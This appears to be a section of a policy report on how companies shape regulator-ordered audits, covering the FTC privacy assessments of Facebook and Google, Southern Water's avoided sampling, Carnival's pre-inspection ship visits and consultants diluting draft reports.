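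The evidence for poor design by the regulators is much more direct. The missing error rate, the changing guidance and the separate lists of questions would have caused delays and inconsistent results even if every consultant had been completely independent, or if the regulators had hired the consultants directly.

However, the official inquiries were better placed to find design faults than biased judgments. GAO visited five consultant teams, sent questionnaires to all of them and analyzed their sampling plans, but it did not re-examine finished files to check the consultants' judgments. Its 2014 analysis used the harm rates the consultants had reported. Treasury OIG studied OCC's oversight. All of these inquiries could have missed a consultant who settled doubtful cases in the bank's favor.

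In Gujarat, engineers revealed the scale of the false reporting by measuring the pollution again. The equivalent here would have been a second team reviewing a random sample of finished files without knowing the first team's decisions. OCC planned to test the consultants' work, but the review ended before OCC had a full process for doing so.

The two explanations also overlap. Vague instructions leave more to a consultant's judgment, and Bazerman and colleagues argue that unconscious bias enters through such judgments. Clearer rules about what counted as an error would have made the reviews more consistent and left less room for leniency. Poor design is enough to explain the delays and inconsistencies, but the published evidence doesn't show whether the consultants were also biased.

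### Audits after chemical accidents

Independence rules can be broader than the OCC's. According to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, a 2024 rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires chemical facilities that have had accidents to get an outside audit of their compliance. The company still hires and pays the auditor, but the auditor may not gain financially from the outcome, apart from the fee, and a "cooling-off" period restricts when the auditor's staff can take a job with the company. These restrictions address the auditor's hope of future rewards, although the company can still look for a lenient auditor.

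These requirements have not lasted long enough to show whether they work. EPA first adopted them in January 2017, repealed them in December 2019 and brought them back in 2024. In March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, and its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (February 2026) proposes to weaken it.

Under the proposal, EPA could either scrap the audit requirement or limit it to facilities that have had two reportable accidents within five years, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Few facilities have had even one, so the second option would leave very few audits. That option would also remove the cooling-off period and end the audit program after ten years.

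One of EPA's stated aims is to remove burdensome requirements when no specific data show that they reduce accidents. It is reasonable to ask for such data about any audit rule, but they are hard to collect when the requirement changes every few years. Another law firm, Spencer Fane, reported on August 7, 2026, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that the comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule later in the year. EPA does not appear to have issued one by early December, so the 2024 rule still stands.

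## Who decides what the audit examines?

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest can report only on what the audit covers. When the FTC ordered outside reviews of privacy at Google and Facebook in 2011 and 2012, it let the companies decide most of what the reviews would cover. The FTC calls the reviewing firm an assessor. Facebook's first assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), found the company's privacy controls effective in three consecutive reports. One of those reports covered the period in which an app collected the data that reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

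### How an early assessment worked

The two orders required each company to run a privacy program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and to obtain an assessment every two years for 20 years. The contracts between companies and assessors are secret, so Gray had to work out the process from the redacted reports. It went roughly like this:

1. Managers described the privacy program in a set of management assertions. Facebook had nine.
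2. They listed the controls, meaning the policies and procedures that were supposed to make the assertions true. Facebook had 61.
3. They chose the type of audit and the criteria for judging the program. Both companies chose an attestation engagement and wrote their own criteria.
4. The assessor, whom the company had hired, tested the listed controls.
5. The assessor certified that the controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.
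6. The company sent its first report to the FTC. Facebook's order required it to hand over later reports only if the FTC asked for them.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) had already published a long, detailed set of privacy principles with sample controls. Auditors could have used these instead of the companies' own criteria, but the AICPA only recommended them. A company could therefore write its own checklist and still meet the order's requirement to follow generally accepted procedures.

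The testing could also be light. Google's assessor wrote that it had "independently tested" each control, but in auditing a test can be an interview in which an employee repeats what the managers have asserted. According to a security expert whom Gray quotes, an assessment checks, for example, whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a full audit would try to set up an account with a weak one.

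FTC officials had expected more from the audits. One of them, Jim Kohm, predicted in 2011 that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said the agency did not want an auditor who would rubber-stamp the company's procedures.

Gray points out that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from something the company overlooked or did not properly disclose. If the company describes its own controls for the audit, it is unlikely to list one for a risk it has overlooked, and an assessor who tests only the listed controls will probably miss that risk too. The same problem arises when auditors check AI developers against safety frameworks the developers wrote themselves. There is still a reasonable case for letting a company describe its own controls, because it knows its systems best and there is no single rulebook for privacy.

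### What Google's assessments left out

Google's assessments covered seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy program, employees working on it, a process for assessing risks, and contracts with outside firms capable of protecting privacy. As evidence, the assessor noted that Google had a public privacy policy, trained some of its employees, and gave managers a form to fill in when a privacy issue arose.

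The public version of the 2012 report was 22 pages long. Google then had about 30,000 employees and ran services as different as email, search and YouTube, but the assessor applied the same seven points to all of them. Gray reads the professional guidance to mean that assessors should assess different product lines separately.

She also found no sign that the assessors had mapped where users' data went, which is usually a central part of a privacy audit. The assessors did not appear to check whether users understood what they had agreed to, or whether the company kept the privacy promises it made outside its official policy. The redacted passages may describe some of this work.

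The FTC sued Google in 2012 for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), the agency acted after a Wall Street Journal report, while Google's assessor, PwC, concluded that the company had a comprehensive privacy program. PwC's first assessment covered the period of the alleged violation, but the public version does not mention it.

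### Gray's remedies

Gray thought the FTC could fix much of this without new legislation. Under the existing orders, it could say that an attestation was not enough, or send back a narrow assessment and ask for a better one. It could also write to the assessor beforehand to explain what it expected. The orders required companies to keep the materials behind each assessment and to answer the FTC's questions within ten days, so the agency could do its own assessment.

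For new orders, Gray suggested listing the subjects that every assessment must cover. She also suggested that the FTC pay a consulting firm to write a common audit protocol, as the US health department had done for medical privacy, though the FTC would need money from Congress to do this. Her more ambitious proposal was for the FTC to hire and direct the assessors while the companies paid. A federal law limits how agencies may use money that Congress has not appropriated, but Gray argued that it does not prevent this arrangement when the spending is part of the remedy for a violation.

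Other proposals would require assessors to consider credible complaints from consumer groups and let companies earn leniency by reporting their own violations. Gray also wanted the FTC to make clear that a favorable assessment does not protect a company from enforcement. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen had argued in 2015 that the agency should not fault the data security of LifeLock, an identity-protection company, when an outside assessor had approved it. If that view prevailed, a narrow assessment would be worse than none, because the company could use it as a defense.

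In 2017 the FTC accused Upromise, which runs a college-savings rewards service, of submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope". The resulting order required Upromise to get the FTC's approval for the assessor and for the scope and design of future assessments. This let the agency object before the work began. But as in the foreclosure review, approval achieves little unless officials examine the plans closely.

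### The companies that Facebook bought

Gray could not tell from the public reports how the assessors had treated businesses that Google and Facebook acquired. Google's latest report at the time mentioned its purchase of Motorola but excluded Motorola's compliance for more than a year after the deal. For Facebook, the answer is in letters that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

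In June 2015 the FTC asked how far PwC's second assessment, which ran from February 2013 to February 2015, had covered newly acquired companies. Facebook (2015) replied that the order limited the assessment to Facebook, Inc., but that the privacy program applied to an acquired company's technology if it became part of a Facebook product. PwC confirmed that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, although it tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them. The affiliates can't be identified from the public copies of the letters.

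PwC addressed its explanation to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC. This was partly a formality, since the FTC had written to Facebook, and PwC offered to speak to the agency's staff directly. But the FTC had ordered the audit, and it learned about the scope through the company being audited, after the work was finished.

The FTC raised the question again in 2017, after the third assessment. By then Facebook had added a control for assessing the risks of acquisitions. Facebook confirmed that PwC had tested this control, and had tested the other privacy controls wherever Facebook applied them to an acquired business. But if Facebook had not applied a control to an acquired business, PwC could not test it there.

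Neither company hid the exclusion from the FTC once the agency asked. PwC had a plausible basis for it, because the order concerned Facebook's own program. The fault lies at least as much with the order, which did not settle whether the audit covered a business that Facebook owned but ran separately.

### How Facebook replaced a control

The clearest example of a company changing what its auditor examined involves Facebook, which gave phone and device makers such as Apple, BlackBerry and Samsung special access to profile data. In some cases, these firms could retrieve information about a user's friends, even friends who believed they had blocked sharing with outside companies.

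Facebook required these manufacturers to go through certification before they got access. In its first assessment, delivered to the FTC in 2013, PwC noted that Facebook had provided little evidence of checking what the manufacturers asserted during certification. PwC warned that this lack of monitoring made wrongly implemented privacy settings harder to detect, but still concluded that the privacy controls as a whole were effective.

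Facebook then changed the control to require manufacturers to agree to its data use policy, according to a 2018 letter from the company to Senator Ron Wyden, reported by MLex. PwC tested the new control in the next two assessments and listed no exceptions. The control was easy to pass because a signed agreement was enough, whether or not the manufacturer kept to it. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be replacing "we delete data within 30 days" with "we have a written deletion policy".

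The episode does not show that any manufacturer misused the data. Facebook also maintained that the access was legal, because the 2012 order had an exception for service providers and Facebook considered the device makers to be service providers. PwC's original warning did reach the FTC. But the agency could not tell from the later clean results whether the problem had gone away, because PwC was no longer testing for it.

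The Cambridge Analytica case exposed a different limit of these audits. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) reports that a personality quiz app gained access to the data of more than 80 million Facebook users, and that Cambridge Analytica bought the data before the 2016 US presidential election. The app collected it in 2014, during the period of PwC's second assessment.

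More careful testing of the 61 controls might not have caught this. The FTC later alleged that Facebook's settings misled users into thinking they had restricted sharing, when outside developers could still collect their data. Much of the problem was therefore in the platform's design, and a control can work exactly as described even when the design is harmful. An assessor who traced where users' data went would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

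David Vladeck, who had praised the assessments as an FTC official in 2012, told MLex in 2019 that the agency would probably write the orders differently now.

### What the 2020 order changed

The FTC wrote its next order for Facebook differently. In 2019 it accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in April 2020. Two of the five commissioners dissented. In a fact sheet, the FTC promised that the new order would require the assessor to "look under the hood" of the privacy program.

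FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) addresses several of the earlier problems directly:

| Early assessments | 2020 order |
|---|---|
| Assessors often relied on management assertions | No finding may rely primarily on them, and the assessor must explain why the evidence is sufficient |
| The assessor certified the listed controls | The assessor must judge each required part of the program and identify "any gaps or weaknesses" |
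| Facebook replaced a control after PwC found a problem | If a safeguard changes during an assessment period, the assessor must test the new one and give a separate statement on the basis for it |
| PwC left out independently run affiliates | The program and its assessment must cover WhatsApp |

Facebook must also give the assessor all relevant information unless it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege. The assessor must keep the documents for five years and give them to the FTC on request, and may not withhold any as confidential.

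A new committee of independent board members meets with the assessor every quarter, including a session without management, so the assessor can raise problems with people who do not run the product teams. Facebook may not appoint or remove an assessor without the approval of both the committee and the FTC. The FTC's right to approve the assessor was probably the smallest change, since Gray's account of Upromise implies that earlier orders already included it.

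The company still selects and pays the assessor. Unlike the Upromise order, this one doesn't require the FTC to approve the scope and design of each assessment, but it does set a minimum in advance. For outside apps, for example, Facebook can no longer rely on a developer's signature alone. It must collect a yearly self-certification from each developer and also monitor compliance through reviews, scans and tests.

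That duty does not extend to service providers, the category in which Facebook had placed the device makers. The order only requires Facebook to choose capable service providers and bind them by contract to protect the data. The definition is now narrow, but a company that meets it could still face little more than the control that PwC had passed without exceptions.

### What Protiviti found

The new assessor was Protiviti, a consulting firm. Its first report, at 230 pages, covered the six months to April 2021. Swift (2021) reported in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses,'* that Protiviti found "substantial additional work" was necessary. It thought Facebook had moved too slowly in some areas and still had to develop independent oversight of its product teams.

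Protiviti also called the program's overall scope "appropriately comprehensive" and found that its main foundations were in place. It wrote that it had not relied on managers' assertions, and it based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body. Facebook responded that the order required a report listing weaknesses, and that the program was only six months into the order's 20-year term.

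Outsiders can't judge how well Protiviti did the work because the public version omits the weaknesses themselves, how Protiviti tested outside apps, and how many documents it reviewed and people it interviewed.

The new order also left Facebook's business model outside the scope of the assessment. Alan Butler, the president of EPIC, told Swift that the company was still collecting data on what people say and where they go online. An assessor can report that Facebook follows its rules for handling this data without asking whether it should collect so much.

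### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC reopened the case, mainly on the basis of Protiviti's findings. In its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the FTC argued that the weaknesses Protiviti found posed substantial risks to the public and that Meta (formerly Facebook) had failed to set up an effective privacy program. It also accused Meta of misleading users about app developers' access to data and about a messaging app for children.

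The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and to require safeguards for information held by businesses that Meta acquires. Meta would also have to stop releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps or weaknesses.

The last proposal would give the assessor far more power. Burstein, Hutnik and Villafranco (2023), in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data*, object that it would put the assessor in charge of every launch on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The proposal could also threaten the assessor's independence, because Meta would still choose and pay the firm, and a critical finding could delay products worth far more than the assessor's fee.

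Meta (2024) replied that the FTC had misunderstood the report. It argued that the order required Protiviti to look for gaps, so finding some did not prove a violation. Meta said most of the gaps concerned things the order did not require. According to Meta, Protiviti had measured the program against a broader framework based on outside standards and its own experience, and had recorded a gap even where it only saw room for improvement.

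Meta gave training as an example. The order required privacy training for employees, but Meta had extended it to interns and contract workers, and the FTC then criticized the completion rate. Another finding concerned the monitoring of outside developers, which Meta said was not required until October 2021, six months after the assessment period ended.

Two experts Meta commissioned added that good compliance programs find weaknesses and fix them, and that a report with no findings should cause more concern than one with some. Meta also pointed to Protiviti's 2023 report, which found no gaps in the vast majority of safeguards. The FTC had begun its case hours before its staff were due to preview those results with Protiviti.

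These are the arguments of a company defending itself, and redactions make many of them impossible to check. But the point about training raises a difficulty. If regulators punish a company for missing standards that it set above the legal minimum, the company has a reason to lower them. Facebook showed how easily a company can do this when it replaced the device-maker control. But if a list of serious weaknesses has no consequences, the company has little reason to fix them. Regulators could reduce this conflict by requiring assessors to separate breaches of the order from suggestions for improvement.

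The dispute is now about who may change the order. Meta argued that only a court could do so, but Timothy Kelly, the federal judge who had approved the 2020 settlement, ruled that he had no jurisdiction. In January 2025 the FTC decided in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that it had the power to modify consent orders. Four months later an appeals court revived Meta's challenge and sent it back to Kelly, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

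MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the US government defended the FTC's power again in April 2026. In November, Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that Meta's lawyer told the judge that only his court had jurisdiction. Three and a half years after the FTC announced its proposed changes, they do not appear to have taken effect.

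### New rules, a new assessor or a bigger penalty?

PwC had approved Facebook's controls three times before Protiviti found substantial weaknesses. Between PwC's last assessment and Protiviti's first, the FTC rewrote the rules, and Facebook changed assessors, paid $5 billion and rebuilt its privacy program almost from scratch. A program in its first six months is likely to have more gaps than an established one, so some of the increase in findings might have appeared under any assessor and any rules.

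The penalty probably explains much of the rebuilding, but it explains the broader assessment less well. Google paid $22.5 million over the Safari case in 2012, and its assessments still covered only the seven points that Gray described in 2018. Facebook's penalty was more than 200 times as large, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a fine alone need not widen an audit if the company can keep its old checklist. A large penalty may also make the regulator watch more closely, which can lead it to put pressure on the auditor. There is a dispute, for example, over whether the FTC pushed Ernst & Young to reach critical findings about Twitter.

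The new rules are the most likely reason that Protiviti reported weaknesses in such detail. The order required it to look for them and barred it from relying mainly on managers' assertions. PwC also reported a gap under the old rules in 2013, but those rules allowed it to give an overall approval and then test an easier control.

The best evidence that the assessor mattered comes from Meta. If most of the gaps did fall outside the order's requirements, then many of them depended on Protiviti's choice of a demanding framework. Another firm could have chosen a narrower one and still met the order. The rules took the choice of criteria away from Facebook's managers but left much of it to an assessor Facebook had selected.

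Protiviti assessed Meta more favorably in 2023 than it had earlier under the same order. Meta attributes the result to improvements in its program, which is plausible because it had spent two years fixing the earlier problems. Protiviti could also have become more lenient as it got to know its client. To tell these explanations apart, the FTC would need a back-check of the same safeguards.

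## How can a company shape the evidence and the report?

Even an assessor with a broad mandate often relies on evidence that the company produces. At Southern Water, which treats sewage for much of southeast England, staff prevented some tests by arranging for no water to be flowing when a sampler came. The regulator's rules counted a missing test as a pass.

### How Southern Water avoided its own tests

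Until 2009 the Environment Agency, which enforces pollution permits in England, sampled the treated water that sewage works release. It then handed the job to the companies, whose permits now require them to take the samples, test them and report the results. This system is called operator self-monitoring. Ofwat, which regulates water prices, also uses the results, and makes companies with too many failing works charge their customers less.

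According to Popplewell (2026), in *Matthew Wright v Medway Magistrates' Court*, the main safeguard against cheating was that samplers worked separately from the sewage works' operators, who were not supposed to know when the samplers were coming.

The weak point was the rule for when a small sewage works had no water flowing out, for example in the middle of the night or during repairs. According to Ofwat (2019), under the Environment Agency's guidance, companies were to assume that the missing sample would have passed, and they did not have to try again. A second sampling program, under a European directive, required the sampler to come back on another day in the same situation.

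Southern Water's staff could easily predict when samples would be taken, because lists of the due dates circulated inside the company. If they expected a works to fail, they could leave the sampler with nothing to sample by sending tankers to carry the wastewater to another works, or by pumping the treated water back to an earlier stage. Employees discussed these methods openly by email, and some felt that senior managers were pressing them to take part.

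Between 2010 and 2017 the company recorded 584 of these "no flow" events. It later judged that 99 were very probably artificial and another 71 probably were, together 29% of the total. The table shows how many sewage works it reported as failing and how many it would have reported if it had taken those 170 events into account.

| Year | Works reported as failing | Works failing after the correction |
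|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5 of 298 | 12 |
| 2014–15 | 3 of 295 | 6 |
| 2015–16 | 2 of 293 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 2 of 293 | 3 |
| 2017–18 | 2 of 309 | 4 |

The corrected figures are estimates, since nobody can now test water that was never sampled. These estimates of the cheating also rely partly on Southern Water's own work. The company sorted the events into probable and improbable ones, although outside consultants reviewed its method.

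Small differences in the reported figures were worth a lot of money. In its annual report for 2015–16, Southern Water wrote that 99.3% of its works had met environmental standards, the best result in its history. The company had reported 100% on a second measure, which gives more weight to works that serve more people. The corrected figure was 97.4%, low enough to trigger the maximum penalty of £16.8 million for the year.

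### What it cost to be caught

Ofwat calculated that Southern Water had avoided £75 million in penalties through its false reports. In 2019 Ofwat decided that a further penalty of £37.7 million was appropriate, its highest ever relative to a company's size. It then reduced this to £3 million because Southern Water agreed to compensate customers instead. Customers were to receive about £123 million over five years, including the avoided penalties, adjusted for the delay.

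Most of that sum returned money that the company should never have kept. The punishment was about £35 million. On these figures alone, cheating would have been profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above roughly two in three. The law let Ofwat impose a penalty of up to 10% of the turnover of the company's wastewater business, or about £56 million. Even with that penalty, the chance of being caught would have had to be nearly 60% for the company to break even on average. The calculation leaves out criminal prosecution and damage to managers' careers, which may deter people most.

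The prosecution took years to begin. In July 2026 the Environment Agency's *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water* announced charges against four former employees, including the former chief executive, Matthew Wright, for conspiracy to defraud the agency and Ofwat between 2012 and 2017. The company and three other people face charges of breaching environmental permits. No court has tried any of these allegations. On the day of the announcement, the High Court rejected Wright's argument that the agency had no power to bring a fraud case.

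Southern Water came across the irregularities in November 2017 while gathering documents that Ofwat had demanded in June, and Ofwat heard about them in March 2018. Without that demand, the practice might have gone on for longer. In its defense, the company said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Former Southern Water CEO charged with fraud for ‘manipulating’ wastewater testing* (2026) that an internal investigation uncovered the failures in 2017 and that it reported them to regulators as soon as it had identified them. It did hire outside lawyers, who searched about three million emails and attachments, and it gave Ofwat evidence against itself.

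### Late reports and broken meters

A company that does its own measuring can also weaken the evidence unintentionally. In July 2019, Southern Water's pumping station at Margate released untreated sewage into the sea. Johnson (2026), in *Environment Agency v Southern Water*, records that an effective notification reached the Environment Agency 32 hours later. By then the tide had come in and gone out twice, and it was hard to tell how much harm the sewage had done. According to the judge, the site apparently had no staff on duty, and workers lacked the training to respond.

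After two more spills in August 2020, the agency gave the discharges a fairly mild rating based on incomplete information. It later said it might have rated them as more serious if it had known everything. The alleged sampling fraud is separate from these offences and from the 51 sewage-discharge offences at 17 sites for which Johnson fined the company £90 million in 2021.

Poor equipment has a similar effect. By January 2019 Southern Water's own review had found 991 problems with permit compliance at 245 of its works. The largest group, 182, concerned the equipment and systems for monitoring performance, and another 61 concerned the designated sampling points. Some of the company's data would have been unreliable even if everyone had been honest.

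### What the government changed

The Environment Agency closed the dry-pipe loophole the year before it announced the charges, about eight years after the company discovered the practice. Samplers who find no flow must now come back. Agency staff now also accompany some of the companies' samplers, and in 2026 the agency began taking its own samples to compare with the companies' results.

The last change is probably the most important, because it resembles the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat. An official who accompanies a sampler can confirm that the sampler fills the bottle correctly, but may not notice that a tanker left the site an hour earlier. The rules still require samplers to be kept apart from the people who run the works. That rule failed at Southern Water because someone circulated the lists.

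The government intends to go further. In a statement on January 20, 2026, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), it promised to replace operator self-monitoring with "open monitoring", in which the public can see data in near real time. Even Water UK, the companies' trade body, wants to scrap self-monitoring because the public does not trust it, though it notes that the government has not fully defined the replacement.

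Live public data would make it much easier to notice a sewage works that runs dry whenever a sample is due. But if the companies own and maintain the sensors, they will still control the evidence, and someone will have to check that the sensors are accurate and in the right place. Members of parliament on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee called for "sufficient verification of data supplied by companies" in *Reforming the water sector* (November 2026). The government has yet to introduce the Water Bill that is meant to begin the wider reforms, according to a December 2 press release from the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, titled *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*.

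### When do companies report honestly on themselves?

Self-reporting failed at Southern Water, but it sometimes worked in a US program that Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, who study regulation and business, examined for several years. Under the program, called the Audit Policy, the EPA reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and fix them.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Immunity from prosecution for the reported violations also made reporting more likely. Their follow-up, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that reported themselves went on to comply better and pollute less. Regulators had meanwhile shifted their attention away from these facilities, which the results suggest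 was reasonable.

Their third study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), is less encouraging for ordered audits. It examined which US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities under close surveillance were more likely to keep them. Those that had promised under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to, as were those with poor compliance records.

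Regulators tend to impose consent orders on companies that have bad records and agree to audits to settle a case. The self-audits that Short and Toffel studied were voluntary, and a company that volunteers a violation may be better run to begin with, so the findings do not transfer directly to companies under consent orders. Still, Southern Water could be expected to report less honestly than the companies in that study, because it stood to lose money if it reported too many failing works and had little reason to think that anyone would take a second sample.

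### Teams that reached the ships first

An outside auditor solves only part of this problem, because the company can still change what the auditor sees. Princess Cruise Lines, part of the Carnival cruise group, pleaded guilty to deliberately dumping oily waste from a ship and covering it up. In April 2017 a court fined it $40 million, the largest criminal penalty ever for intentional pollution from ships, and put it on probation for five years.

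During that time, all the Carnival companies' ships that used US ports had to follow a court-supervised environmental plan. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the plan included audits by an independent outside firm and oversight by a court-appointed monitor. This arrangement was much stronger than that of most ordered audits, with a judge who could punish the company for disobeying.

Carnival sent its own teams to ships ahead of the inspections without telling the court. In 2019 Princess returned to court for six probation violations, two of which involved these undisclosed visits, Marine Link reports. Travel Agent Central's *Carnival Corp. to Pay $20 Million Fine Over Probation Violations* reports that other violations included falsifying training records and dumping food waste mixed with plastic in Bahamian waters, and that the company continued its quick clean-ups after the court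 ordered it to stop. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty* attributes the violations to senior Carnival management. The companies admitted the violations and paid another $20 million.

Repairing ships just before an audit can justify punishing a company because auditors visit only some of the ships and use them to judge the others. Most organizations tidy up before an inspection, and the repaired ships really are in better condition, but they no longer show what the rest of the fleet is like. Suppose 30 ships in a fleet of 100 have faulty equipment for treating oily water. An auditor who visits 20 ships picked at random should find about six with the fault. If a team has quietly repaired those six, the auditor finds none and reports that the fleet is in good order, while 24 ships still have the fault.

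Carnival could have run the same visits legitimately by telling the auditor about them and handing over a list of what its teams had found and fixed. The list would have improved the audit by showing the auditor what to look for on the other ships. Unannounced inspections would also help, but they are hard to arrange on a ship, because someone has to let the auditor on board and often find them a cabin.

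Princess later admitted violating its probation a second time. It had not properly set up the independent internal office it was supposed to have for investigating incidents. Prosecutors said management had limited what the investigators could look into, and had influenced and delayed their draft reports.

### What New York's consultants took out

A company's last chance to shape an audit is while the report is being drafted, and the best evidence of how this happens comes from New York. Between 2013 and 2015 the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, took action against three consulting firms over reports on banks that had handled payments for customers in countries under US sanctions, such as Iran. The department had obtained the firms' drafts and emails, so it could compare the consultants' early drafts with the final reports that regulators read.

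Deloitte's case concerned Standard Chartered, a British bank. In 2004 the bank had agreed with its regulators to improve its controls against money laundering and to hire an outside firm to review past transactions. Deloitte's draft report included a recommendation about a type of payment message that did not have to name the original customer, and explained how banks could use it to get around the controls. Standard Chartered was using such messages to hide that Iranian customers were involved. Deloitte removed the recommendation, mainly because the bank objected to it. In an email, a Deloitte partner called the new text a "watered-down version".

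In 2013, Deloitte paid $10 million and agreed to take no new consulting work for one year at banks that the department regulates. The department had also found that Deloitte gave Standard Chartered confidential reports about other clients. It did not find that Deloitte intentionally helped launder money, and the firm had previously said that it did its job properly and knew of no misconduct by the bank's staff.

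The changes went further at PwC, which reviewed past payments by the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ. Late in the review, PwC learned that the bank had told employees to strip payment messages of information that would have alerted American banks to a sanctioned country. This cast doubt on the whole review, because PwC had been searching those messages for signs of sanctioned customers. PwC wrote in an early draft that it would have used a different approach if it had known about the instructions from the start.

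The bank asked PwC to remove that sentence. PwC replaced it with a statement that the instructions had not affected the completeness of the data and that PwC's method was appropriate. It also cut most of its discussion of the instructions, including an English translation that referred to "enemy countries" of the United States. In 2014 PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year ban on some consulting work by its regulatory advice unit. PwC emphasized that the case was about a single job completed more than six years earlier. The bank had already paid $250 million over the payments themselves, and later in 2014 it paid another $315 million for misleading regulators, partly by pressuring PwC.

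The case against Promontory, the firm that had reviewed foreclosures at Bank of America, was more disputed. Standard Chartered hired it in 2009 to examine its transactions with sanctioned customers. In August 2015 the department accused Promontory of softening the language of its reports and leaving out terms that might prompt questions from regulators. Promontory had made some of the changes at the request of the bank or its lawyers and others on its own initiative.

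Promontory rejected the findings and said it would go to court. Two weeks later it settled, paying $15 million and giving up some new work for six months. It acknowledged only that some of its actions had not met the department's *current* requirements for consultants, which leaves open whether it had broken any rule that applied at the time. Promontory depended on the department for access to confidential information about banks, so it had a strong reason to settle even if it believed it was right.

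All three penalties were against firms whose clients had broken the law on a large scale. The changes Promontory made on its own are perhaps the most worrying, because there was no request from the bank for an investigator to find. A consultant who knows what a client dislikes can leave it out of the first draft.

### AMP and the 25 drafts

AMP, one of Australia's largest financial companies, had charged customers for financial advice they never received and misled the securities regulator about it. Its board hired a law firm, Clayton Utz, to investigate, and in October 2017 AMP gave the regulator the firm's report, describing it as independent. No regulator had ordered the report, but AMP used it like an ordered audit, as an outsider's account that the regulator could rely on.

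In April 2018 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, heard that the report had gone through 25 drafts. The people who commented on them included AMP's chair, Catherine Brenner, and its chief lawyer. Some comments were about what the report would say about the chief executive, Craig Meller, and how much he had known. Brenner, Meller and the chief lawyer all left the company within weeks.

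AMP's board maintained that nobody had acted improperly in preparing the report, and the company argued that the findings had remained the lawyers' own. The report led to no criminal charges. In 2022 a court fined AMP companies A$14.5 million, but the fine was for charging some pension customers for advice they could no longer receive.

Some of the people who commented on the drafts had a personal stake in the report, because the investigation covered their own conduct or that of close colleagues. AMP did not tell the regulator how involved they had been. A reader who knew about the comments could have given the report less weight. The number of drafts made headlines but matters less. It proves little, because a complicated investigation might take a careful law firm 25 drafts, and a key paragraph could be dishonestly removed as early as the second.

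### Correcting a draft and diluting it

Companies need to see drafts because their staff are often the only people who would notice that an auditor has misread a contract, confused two departments or got a date wrong. Obvious mistakes also make a report easier for the company to dismiss. GAO routinely sends its drafts to the federal agencies it audits and usually prints their comments in the published report. There can also be good reasons to remove true statements, such as a description of a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed.

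One way to tell a correction from a dilution is to ask two questions about each edit:

1. Did the company give the auditor evidence that the draft was wrong or unsupported?
2. Does the new text leave the regulator at least as well informed about the problem?

An edit that passes both tests corrects the report. If the draft was accurate and the new text makes the problem harder to see, the edit dilutes the report, no matter who suggested it.

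Removing PwC's sentence about using a different approach fails on both counts. The sentence was about PwC's own methods, so the bank could hardly correct it. A regulator who read the draft would have asked what the other approach might have found, and perhaps ordered a new search, but the final text gave no reason to ask.

PwC could conceivably have looked at the data again and concluded that the instructions made no difference. In that case, it could have kept the original point and added the new one, by writing that it had learned about the instructions late, checked whether they affected the results, and found that they did not. The regulator could then have judged whether the check was good enough.

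The test works less well for recommendations. Deloitte's advice about payment messages was neither true nor false, so Standard Chartered could not have disproved it. An auditor may also have a good reason to drop a recommendation, for instance if the company shows that it would be expensive and achieve little. The second question is more useful here, because an auditor with a good reason for dropping the advice should be willing to give the regulator both the advice and the reason.

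To apply the test, someone needs the drafts. New York's regulator had to obtain them years later, when it was already investigating the banks. If auditors had to keep every draft along with the company's comments, a regulator could check the edits at any time, though some auditors and companies would probably start discussing sensitive points by phone. Readers of the final report can't tell that a sentence was cut between drafts, whereas open redaction, which AI developers use on some outside reviews, shows them that something is missing.

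### Why nobody knows how common this is

All of these cases came to light because someone with unusual powers was investigating. Ofwat demanded internal documents from Southern Water, a judge and a monitor were supervising Carnival, New York's regulator was already pursuing the banks, and AMP had to answer to a Royal Commission. The cases show that companies can manipulate samples, prepare ships and rewrite drafts, even under a court's supervision. They provide almost no evidence of how many companies do it, because an audit with unnoticed interference looks the same from outside as one with none.

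The cases may not be typical either. Investigators found the New York edits because the banks' underlying conduct was so serious. Milder edits, such as changing a "must" to a "should", may be far more common. Or most auditors may refuse companies' requests for such changes, which would leave an accurate report and no scandal. A regulator could find out by comparing the first and last drafts of a random sample of finished audits.

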